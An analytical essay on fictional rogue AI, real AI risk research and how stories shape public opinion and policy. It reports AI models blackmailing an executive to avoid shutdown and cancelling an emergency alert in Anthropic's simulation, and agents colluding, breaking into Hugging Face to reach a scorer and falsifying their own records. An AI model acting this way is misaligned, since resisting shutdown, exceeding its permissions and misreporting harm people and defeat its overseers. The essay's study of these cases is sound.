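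In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), polite black robots take over an American town without a war. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they put safety before obedience whenever the two conflict. They do all the work and forbid anything that might cause an injury. Their inventor, an old man called Sledge, tries to destroy the machine that directs them and fails. The robots operate on his brain, and he wakes up content. The main character sees this and pretends to be happy, for fear that they will operate on him next. The robots never get angry, and they seem to believe they are doing people good.

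Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the machine's position. Lantz based it on Bostrom's imaginary AI that makes paperclips. Schneier on Security (2023) lists that AI, along with rebellious artificial servants, among the monsters people invoke when they warn about AI. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip, and sales pay for more wire and better machines. Good work, such as curing cancer or baldness, earns the trust of the humans in charge, who allow more processors and memory. Eventually the player uses that trust to release a fleet of hypnotic drones, after which humans no longer figure in the game and the Earth becomes raw material.

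The player of *Universal Paperclips* never has to dislike anyone. While trying to raise a number on the screen, the player discovers instrumental goals such as winning trust, gaining computing power and removing obstacles. At the end, when the rest of the universe has been used up, the player can dismantle the machine itself to make the last few clips. A system that valued survival only as a means to its goal would do the same, but Skynet never would. The game is weak as a forecast because nobody trains a chatbot to maximise one simple count, and researchers disagree about whether current training produces anything with such a fixed goal.

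### GLaDOS's reward

In *Portal 2*, the pleasure that GLaDOS's body gives for each completed test resembles the scores that developers give a model's attempts during training. The comparison works best for Wheatley, who chases completed tests and neglects the laboratory. Aperture presumably ran tests to learn something from them, but the reward is for completing them, so Wheatley's behavior is a decent comic example of specification gaming.

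Wheatley's reward in *Portal 2* is a poor analogy for reward in AI training. He feels his reward and schemes to get more of it, whereas a model in training need not feel its score or even detect it. Training produces a system with whatever tendencies scored well, which may or may not include chasing scores. It also helps form the model's character, whereas GLaDOS and Wheatley have their characters before they receive the reward, so the same reward can ruin him and, if she is telling the truth, hardly matter to her. Wheatley's pleasure also fades like a drug's, which has no counterpart in training.

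### Blackmail in a simulated office

A simulation Anthropic published in June 2025 tested whether models would act against a company they worked for. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional firm's email and let them act without supervision. In the best-known scenario, the model reads in the emails that it will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair, but nobody tells it to use the information.

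Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, VentureBeat reported. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder adds that Claude's 96% came from a text-only version of the test. In another scenario, where Johnson's life is in danger in a server room, most of the models cancelled the emergency alert.

The researchers designed the situations to put models under pressure and left out safeguards such as monitoring, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. VentureBeat calls the server-room scenario highly contrived. Direct instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. At the time, the researchers said they hadn't seen such behaviour in real use, and one of them, Aengus Lynch, said that restrictions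 on what models may do mostly prevented it.

The researchers also asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real or a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. This is worrying if it means that Claude behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. But Claude sorted the cases itself, and whatever led it to call a case real may also have made blackmail more likely.

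One variation of the experiment is hard to explain if an AI resists shutdown only to finish its task. The researchers told some models that a newer, better model with the same objectives would replace them. The task would still get done, so a system whose only goal was the task would have no reason to object, but some models blackmailed anyway. A few wrote that they didn't trust the replacement, which is consistent with protecting the task, but others wrote that "self-preservation is critical". They may have treated survival as an end in itself, or they may have written what a threatened machine in a story would say.

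### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in a test, but the victim was a real company. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes many agents acting together, rather than one machine escaping from its box. OpenAI had set a large number of agents cybersecurity exercises, some of which it had mistakenly made impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack.

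METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons they gave. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted access to the automatic scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

For about 60 of them, the main reason was to understand the scorer or get its code. METR didn't have time to check the tags in detail, so the exact numbers may be off.

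If the tags are roughly right, hundreds of agents attacked a company to pass a test. This is specification gaming on a much larger scale than the boat's. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours. They expected the scorer to check how they had got them, but OpenAI hadn't built any such check. The interest in credentials looks like an instrumental goal, since many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

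Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they were trying to fool the scorer, and saw only rare, weak signs that they meant to deceive people. But people rely on the same records, so this finding is only partly reassuring.

Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the others could learn from the result. This would be very strange behavior for Skynet. One agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The first half of this is consistent with the shutdown arithmetic, since an agent gains nothing by staying on if its task is impossible. But under that arithmetic, the agent has no reason to help the others.

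This evidence has limits. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says any important removals are marked. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

### Is the technical worry itself science fiction?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is known for calling language models "stochastic parrots", which repeat likely words without understanding them. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she argues that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia are telling the same story. In her view, both claim that all-powerful machines are inevitable and close, and both help to sell the product. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*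 (2026) quotes her as saying that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

Bender argues that because people have something in mind when they write, readers imagine a mind behind any fluent text. Companies encourage this illusion by making chatbots call themselves "I". Bender and Inie (2026) add in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that such language puts the software "in the driver's seat" and hides the people responsible for it. By this standard, even "the agents attacked Hugging Face" is misleading, because it leaves out the company that set impossible tasks and failed to keep the agents apart.

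The *Los Angeles Times* column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) similarly argues that the bots remain under human control, and that their handlers encouraged them and then stopped paying attention. It cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that all three would require human action and that even a determined attacker would face serious obstacles, though they couldn't rule out extinction.

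The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told Vesti.bg that the fear appeals to people in the industry because they are projecting the values of Silicon Valley start-ups, above all growth at any cost, onto their machines. Others think the fear does harm by drawing attention away from surveillance, lost jobs and the power of technology companies. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, warning that regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology that already exists.

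Bender's case against machine minds is strong against Skynet, which has to become conscious before it can rebel, but much weaker against specification gaming, because the boat program drove in circles whether or not it had a mind. Bengio likewise replies that a system needn't be self-aware to be dangerous. The blog post *"The AI Con" Con*, a response to a book Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, objects that Bender and Hanna consider only text prediction and ignore what models learn in later training. That omission matters here because a model can learn to cheat during that later training.

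The column's claim that the bots are still under control is hard to reconcile with METR's account. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and Hugging Face had to lock the last of them out. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed by September 2026 that their agents had broken into other companies. But the column is right that people could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and few safety researchers would disagree, since their job is to prevent such failures.

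Vermeer's objection is harder to answer. The Nation quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an informed person's impression, but METR's report contains no measurement to support it. When a group of agents cheats on a test, we learn that it will break some rules, but not whether it could defeat everyone who would try to stop it, or whether it would want to.

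Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, respond to the charge that worrying about future AI distracts from present problems. They argue that nobody has to choose between the two, because work on safe machines would help with present problems too. This argument is more convincing for engineering than for politics, where time and attention are scarce.

### Is "indifference, not malice" too neat?

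Unlike Hawking's dam builder, who doesn't think about the ants, many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack thought about what they were doing. METR found that they often recognised that it was out of bounds, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another noted that the attack went beyond the intended task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of them alerted a human, and at most six considered it. In a person, we would call this knowing disregard, which is worse than indifference but isn't malice. The agents were also eager to help one another, which the usual picture of a machine that pursues a single goal leaves out.

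A theory from Anthropic's researchers moves further from the idea of an indifferent AI. *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human* (Weatherby, 2026) describes the theory in order to attack it. The researchers compared their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to live up to the name. On this theory, a model that learns to cheat at one thing takes on the identity of a wrongdoer and then behaves badly in other ways, whether or not the harm serves a task. Such a model might reject a harmless way to cut the hospital's electricity bill because a villain would reject it. That would meet the test for malice, at least as far as the model's behaviour goes.

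Weatherby objects that this treats computer programs as if they had souls, and that such language spreads from research into headlines and policy. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected similarly to a popular account of the Hugging Face incident that described secret AI "civilizations". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that he called the account "dangerously misleading", although he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. The objection to the vocabulary is fair. But one can restate Anthropic's theory without Edmund, as the testable claim that training a model to cheat at one thing makes it more likely to misbehave at others.

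METR's investigation can't settle the matter, because it didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In Vesti.bg, Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether models that resist shutdown really feel threatened or are only acting out the science fiction in their training text, and she doubts that the answer matters much to the people affected. It makes little difference to someone who is being blackmailed, but it matters to developers, who need a better scoring rule if a model is gaming its score and different training data if it is acting out fiction.

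## Do the stories change what the public believes about AI?

Most people encounter fictional AI years before they learn anything about how real AI works, so it would be surprising if the stories didn't affect their beliefs, but the size and direction of the effect are harder to establish. Researchers have asked people what they watch and what they expect of AI, and a few have shown people a film or a picture and measured how their views changed. They generally found smaller effects than complaints about *The Terminator* suggest, and some results point in the opposite direction.

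### How a story could change a belief

A film can change people's beliefs even when they know it is fiction. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who wonders whether people could lose control of AI can easily picture Skynet. No example of an AI with a badly chosen scoring rule is as famous, so that danger may seem less likely even to people who have heard of it.

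Repeated exposure to these stories could have a slower effect. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that heavy viewers of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it, which he called cultivation. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. If it holds for science fiction, people who watch a lot of it should see AI more as the genre portrays it than people who watch little. But counts of hostile and friendly machines in fiction are unreliable, and audiences know friendly machines like R2-D2 as well as hostile ones like HAL, so the theory doesn't clearly predict fear.

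Absorption in a story may matter too. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that readers who were more immersed in a story formed beliefs closer to it. One explanation is that absorbed people argue back less. For example, a viewer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* waiting to see whether Bowman gets back into the ship may not ask why one computer controls the doors. But Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) stress in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* that audiences sometimes do argue back, so what viewers take from a film can differ from its message.

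People may also use fiction as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, complained about this in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that writers invent and select events to make a good story, so those events aren't a sample of what happens in the world. Someone who expects a war with machines because of Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, is relying on what James Cameron thought would make a good film. Sceptics who dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film make the same mistake, since they treat the film as evidence against the risk.

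Some experiments suggest that people take ordinary facts from fiction. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes studies in which people read a story containing true and false statements, then used both kinds in their answers to a general-knowledge quiz. They did so less often, but still did, when the story was set in a fantastic world. On this evidence, science fiction should have some influence on beliefs about AI, though less than hospital dramas have on beliefs about hospitals.

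### What comes to mind when people hear "AI"

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people online, weighting the sample to represent the UK population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as a computer that learns or makes decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. About 8% expressed anxiety without being asked how they felt, often in a single word such as "creepy".

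The robots in the answers could have come from films, but also from reports about car factories or from the robot vacuum cleaners some people own. Only 14 of the answers mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*, and six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), perhaps only because the question contained its title.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that used a different question. In March 2020, a representative sample of 1,936 American adults gave the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Of these, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet (35 people). Americans may think of films more than Britons do, but the difference between about 2% and 11% is also what one would expect if films come to mind quickly and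 people set them aside when they have to explain what AI is.

Neither survey suggests that most people think of a killer machine first. The most common answer in the American survey was "robot", given by 554 people, which could mean a friendly robot. When Nader and colleagues asked which images people associated with AI in entertainment, 647 of 1,222 Americans chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

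The number of people who seem to fear a machine takeover depends heavily on the question:

| Survey | What people had to do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues, United States | Mention a takeover or the end of the world as the first thing that comes to mind | 3% |
| Nader and colleagues, United States | Tick "take over the world" on a list of things AI can do | 19% |
| Cave and colleagues, United Kingdom | Rate it likely that AI might make computers "more powerful than us" | 30% |
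| Cave and colleagues, United Kingdom | Say that they feel concerned about that possibility | 45% |

The British statement doesn't describe a revolt. Cave and colleagues wrote it to represent uprising, one of the four fears that Cave and Dihal had identified in stories, but a person could agree that computers will become more powerful than us and still expect them to obey. More people in the same survey, 51%, were concerned that people would rely too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships.

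*What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists several reasons why such polls are hard to interpret. One is that "AI" covers many different things and its meaning keeps shifting. Two people may give the same answer even though one is thinking of a chatbot and the other of Skynet.

### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) gave 287 people a list of 12 films, about half with friendly robots and half with unfriendly ones, and a questionnaire that measures negative attitudes to robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frightening films made people afraid of robots. The correlation was −0.28 (0 means no relationship and −1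 a perfect inverse one), so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

The researchers also looked at the films one at a time. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E* were slightly more positive about robots than people who hadn't. None of the films with unfriendly robots, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, made a significant difference.

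Familiarity is one explanation. Riek and colleagues compare the result to a theory about prejudice, which holds that contact with members of another group makes people like the group more. But people also choose what they watch, and the researchers acknowledge that those who enjoy science fiction were probably already interested in technology. This self-selection can completely hide a harmful effect.

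Suppose each robot film lowers a viewer's warmth towards robots by 1 point on a 100-point scale. Technology enthusiasts start at 70, watch eight films and end at 62. Everyone else starts at 50, watches two and ends at 48. A researcher who surveys them afterwards will find that the people who saw eight films are 14 points warmer than those who saw two, and may wrongly conclude that robot films make people like robots.

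Riek and colleagues surveyed 287 people in two groups, neither of which was a cross-section of the public. They questioned 132 at a London event where people had bought tickets to dress up and explore sets from *Blade Runner* before watching it. These people answered just before entering a room with a real robot that copied their facial expressions. The other 155 answered online.

The same pattern has appeared with a stranger technology, uploading human minds to computers. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of it, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and several other differences. Yet in episodes of the television series *Black Mirror*, people keep uploaded minds as servants or torture them. Perhaps a frightening story can make a technology exciting. David Kirby, who studies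 science in the cinema, credits the horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) with creating enthusiasm for virtual reality. Or perhaps people who already liked the idea of uploading their minds watched more science fiction. Background questions are unlikely to rule this out, because they would have to measure how interested people were in technology before they watched.

Nader and colleagues asked more directly about the fear in these stories, that AI could take over the world. About as many of their respondents got information about AI from entertainment (560) as from the news (572). Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over. They were more likely to say that AI could replace human jobs, but so were those who named the news.

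The researchers did find a link between thinking that entertainment depicts AI realistically and believing that AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who thought the depictions were realistic, 108 (24%) said AI could take over, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who thought they weren't. They report this as a ratio of 1.3 and call it statistically significant, but a gap of five percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The result was probably significant because the test also included people who took no side on realism, a large group that ticked the takeover option least often.

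Even a larger gap wouldn't show that films caused the belief, because a person who already expects a takeover has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI than those who found it unrealistic, and much more likely to imagine having an affectionate relationship with an AI. They were less likely to say that AI could take people's jobs or spy on them. A person who takes films as a guide may expect both romance and an AI takeover but overlook these more ordinary problems.

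Audiences don't always take a portrayal as its writers might expect, either. In the same survey, 31% called the portrayal of AI in the *Portal* games positive, 15% called it negative and 39% called it a mixture. For the *Terminator* films, the figures were 16% positive and 35% negative. Yet GLaDOS, the main AI in the first *Portal* game, lies repeatedly and eventually attempts murder. The raters may have liked her for being funny, or some may not have known the games well.

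To prepare for the survey, the researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2*, *Portal* and other works to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and that person rejected the films' version. The participant described an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is much closer to Bostrom's paperclip maker than to Skynet, so at least one viewer could watch a rogue-AI story and still hold a technical worry that owed little to it.

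### Asking the same people twice

A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, partly addresses the self-selection problem. Brewer and colleagues returned to 1,205 of their respondents in September 2020, six months after the first interview. Both times they asked about support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. They could then test whether science-fiction viewing predicted changes in a person's score, which matters more than whether fans started with higher scores.

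Watching science fiction had no clear effect. After adjusting for people's first scores and many background differences, those who watched it nearly every day ended up about 0.06 points higher than those who rarely did. The margin of error runs from about 0.1 points lower to 0.2 higher, which is consistent with a small effect in either direction but not a large one. Following technology news made more difference, as people who did so nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than people who rarely did.

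Science fiction did matter in combination with technology news and conversation. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers of science fiction had a predicted value of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who didn't follow the news, the two groups hardly differed. Conversation seemed to have the opposite effect. Science-fiction fans who never talked about technology with friends or family had a predicted value of 2.65, compared with 1.77 for fans who talked about it regularly, the largest gap in the study.

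Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which they found more often hopeful than frightening, encouraged fans to think of the friendly machines and discount the menacing ones. In conversation, fans may have talked more about the menacing ones because they are more fun to discuss. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody recorded the conversations. A fan who follows the news and also discusses it falls under both patterns. Adding all three combinations that the researchers tested raised the share of variation their model accounted for only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

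The survey has two other limits. It asked how often people watched science fiction but not which kind, so it can't distinguish fans of *Star Trek*'s Data from fans of *The Terminator*. It also covered only six months. If the films changed people's views decades earlier, for example when they first saw HAL in 1968, the first interview would already include the effect, and a study of change would miss it.

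### What happens when researchers choose the story

Experiments remove self-selection by randomly assigning people to films. Technology enthusiasts then end up in every group in roughly equal numbers, so any difference between the groups afterwards must come from the film or from luck.

Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2021 with James Bingaman as first author. Participants received a description of AI as either a source of social progress or a Pandora's box, along with pictures of either Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film, or harmless helper robots. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful description with the helpers, and lowest among those who got the Pandora's box description with the villains. The pictures seem to have mattered most when they matched the words. The experiment measured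 support right after participants saw the pictures, while they were fresh in memory, so it can't show whether the attitudes lasted.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter also tested whether reminding people of science fiction changes their views on autonomous weapons, in a 2018 study that they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and about which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have killer machines in mind when asked about the weapons. Across the whole sample, neither the question order nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference.

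People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and those among them who answered the film questions first were even more opposed. The first finding is open to the same doubt as Riek's, because nobody assigned the films. The second is better evidence, because the order of the questions was random. It suggests that reminding people of the films affects those who have seen many of them. However, the summary gives no sizes for these effects, and looking at a subgroup after finding nothing overall raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect.

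Science fiction could affect its fans even if a survey finds no effect in its sample as a whole. If one person in ten shifts by 10 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else moves, the average shifts by one point, which a survey of 1,000 people would probably miss. Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons for leaving the decision to kill to humans. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' opposition has more to do with the weapons than with the films. People don't always know where their opinions come from, but good reasons for opposing the weapons can explain the opposition without *The Terminator*.

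Appel and colleagues showed students a whole film, whereas neither of the experiments above involved watching a story. The film was *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory whose care robot becomes his friend and helps him return to burglary. Of the 56 students whose answers they analysed, 29 had been randomly assigned to this film and 27 to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The students filled in a questionnaire straight after the film and another about 16 days later.

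Students who watched *Robot and Frank* rated their understanding of what a care robot could do a full point higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than the other group did. The gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot or get one for a relative. The difference was 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 later, with a margin of error of about half a point each way. The researchers would have needed roughly 500 people for each film to detect a difference that small reliably.

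Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot. Students with a clearer idea felt that the robot fitted better with their lives and principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use it. Random assignment supports only the link between the film and the clearer idea. The other links are correlations among the students' answers, and some students may have already liked the idea of a care robot. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of a machine could put some people off it, which would help explain why the overall effect was so small.

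The robot in this film is friendly, and the researchers warn that a story about human hubris might have produced a more negative result. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than those who read a leaflet about it. So a sympathetic story can make a machine less alarming, at least for a while. These experiments don't test whether *The Terminator* has the opposite effect, though that would be reasonable to expect. None of them showed people a full rogue-AI film and then asked whether humans could lose control of a real system.

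The experiment with *Robot and Frank* suggests that a film can more easily teach people what a machine is like than change what they want to do about it. If the same is true of rogue-AI stories, they may affect what people imagine when they worry about AI more than how much they worry. For example, someone already uneasy about AI might start to picture a resentful machine with a red eye.

### Can anyone still separate the films from the news?

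Recent surveys still find a gap between the public and experts over losing control of AI. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity and that humans would no longer be able to control it. Across the whole list, the experts on average thought the developments more likely than the public did, so the public's answers on these two weren't part of a general tendency to expect more from AI.

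Films could explain some of that gap, but the researchers didn't ask about them, and experts watch films too. The experts may know more about the technology's limits, or be inclined to think well of their own field. The researchers also recruited them by inviting about 450 people they knew or could reach by email. The disagreement between the two groups doesn't show that the public is wrong, since nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

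Much of what people think about AI also has little to do with robots rising up. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked about eight uses of AI for *BSA 42*, a report on British attitudes. People thought the benefits most clearly outweighed the concerns for detecting cancer from scans and for facial recognition by the police. They were most negative about driverless cars and mental health chatbots. Police facial recognition probably wouldn't rank near the top if dystopian fiction dominated public opinion. Concern about it was higher among Black respondents (57%) than among the public as a whole (39%). Sippy and colleagues connect this with growing evidence that such systems are biased against ethnic minorities, so the concern comes from the real world rather than from fiction.

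The surveys that measured what people watched and their attitudes to AI or robots date mostly from 2010 to 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In those years, few people had seen an AI do anything on its own except in fiction. Someone who says today that AI could escape human control may have got the idea from *The Terminator*, or from reading about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Comparing polls from before and after such an event won't separate the influence of films from that of news, because the news, the films and people's own experience with chatbots all changed at the same time.

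The news also spreads ideas from the films, as when an Associated Press story about "Skynet Day" introduced Skynet to readers who had never seen *The Terminator*. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 American news stories from 2020 and found a theme of social progress in 55% and a Pandora's box theme in 33%. They thought this hopeful coverage explained why fans who followed the news became keener on AI. If they were right, fans who follow much darker coverage should become less keen, which a new panel survey could test.

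An experiment could still isolate the effect of one more exposure. Researchers could give everyone the same factual report of the Hugging Face break-in, add an image from *The Terminator* for half of them, and ask what the agents were trying to do. Asking only how worried people felt would tell the researchers less, because the report alone gives people good reason to worry. They could instead count answers that appear in the films but not in the report, such as that the agents had become conscious or hated people. If these answers were more common among people who saw the image, it would have led some of them to believe something false about the agents.

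An experiment that shows one more image to people who already know the Skynet story would measure only the effect of that image. Measuring how forty years of Skynet have affected the public as a whole would require a similar public that had never heard of it.

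## Have the stories influenced policy and the public argument about AI risk?

Journalists have credited films with changing how two American presidents thought about computers, Ronald Reagan in 1983 and Joe Biden in 2023. A film's effect on a president is easier to study than its effect on the public, because his aides can remember what he watched and what he asked next. The evidence is much better for Reagan than for Biden.

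### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer by mistake and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983, the week it came out. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* recounts a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen on 8 June, where Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail.

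Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyber war, Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy on protecting government computers and communications.

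The film almost certainly prompted Reagan's question, since he retold the plot before asking it. It is less clear whether the directive depended on the question. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton about Willis Ware, a computer scientist who saw the security problem sixteen years before Reagan did and wrote a classified paper in 1967, when the forerunner of the internet was about to start up. Ware also advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, so the film may have been how his warning first reached Reagan.

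The drafting was also quick. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft directive with nearly the same title as the final one, is catalogued under 1 September 1983, less than three months after Vessey's answer. Reagan's question may have made the agencies hurry, or they may already have been at work and gained the president's attention because of it.

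Congress's route to the same policy also had a link to *WarGames*. A House subcommittee opened its hearings in September 1983 by playing a clip from the film. It also had a real case to discuss, because a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into several computer systems that summer. Testimony by the GAO, Congress's auditing office, cites the report on computer security that the subcommittee published in April 1984.

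The causal claim is therefore well supported for the question, moderately supported for the timing of the directive and weakly supported for its contents. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), starts from the rapid growth of microelectronics and the merging of computers with telecommunications. A CIA paper on it describes its aim as defence against the "hostile intelligence threat", which means foreign spies rather than teenagers.

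The directive that followed Reagan's viewing of *WarGames* addressed one danger in the film, a boy getting into a computer, but not the other, a computer that can't tell a game from a war. *AI might be watching you, but here are some ways you can* (2026), an Associated Press list of movies about AI carried by ABC News, credits Reagan's viewing with early safeguards for government computers. That is roughly right, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the film led to a policy on AI.

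### Biden and the Entity

In 2023, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the film that introduced the Entity, at Camp David. On 30 October he signed an executive order on AI that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

The link between the film and the order comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports Reed's remark that if the president wasn't worried about AI before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. The phrase "plenty more" implies that Biden was already worried.

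Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and quoted the same remark, a joke by an aide, as support. Millard went further in an opinion piece, suggesting that this might be the only executive order Tom Cruise had ever inspired. Neither added any evidence that the Entity had led to the order.

Biden was discussing AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in July, which counts against the stronger claims about the film's influence on the order. Boak and O'Brien report that his science advisers focused on AI at two meetings, and so did his cabinet. Aides had shown him fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien trace the labelling rule to his worry about fakes. The Entity also fakes voices, so the film may have made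 that existing worry more vivid, but nobody has identified a line in the order that would be different if he hadn't seen it.

### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Carpenter (2016), *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, suggests that science fiction held the campaign back before it helped, even though the name makes the campaign look like a product of *The Terminator*. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who worked with Kevin Young on the survey about autonomous weapons, interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for the study.

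*The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) describes how journalists were using *Terminator* references in reports on military robots by 2007. When a group of worried scientists asked established disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because of the hype. They expected the public to dismiss the subject as science fiction, or critics to accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. The coalition didn't launch until April 2013.

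The earliest statement on these weapons by a non-governmental organisation already contains a defensive line about readers who might dismiss them as "science fiction". Because that line dates from the time, it supports what the campaigners told her later. One might distrust their account on its own, since campaigners have a reason to remember themselves as sober people.

On this account, the campaign adopted its name because the press had already attached the image to the subject. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, borrowed a rule from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." The campaigners then tried to move the discussion away from that image. Their mascot is a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and their coordinator, Mary Wareham, said they had told the press from the beginning that they weren't talking about the Terminator.

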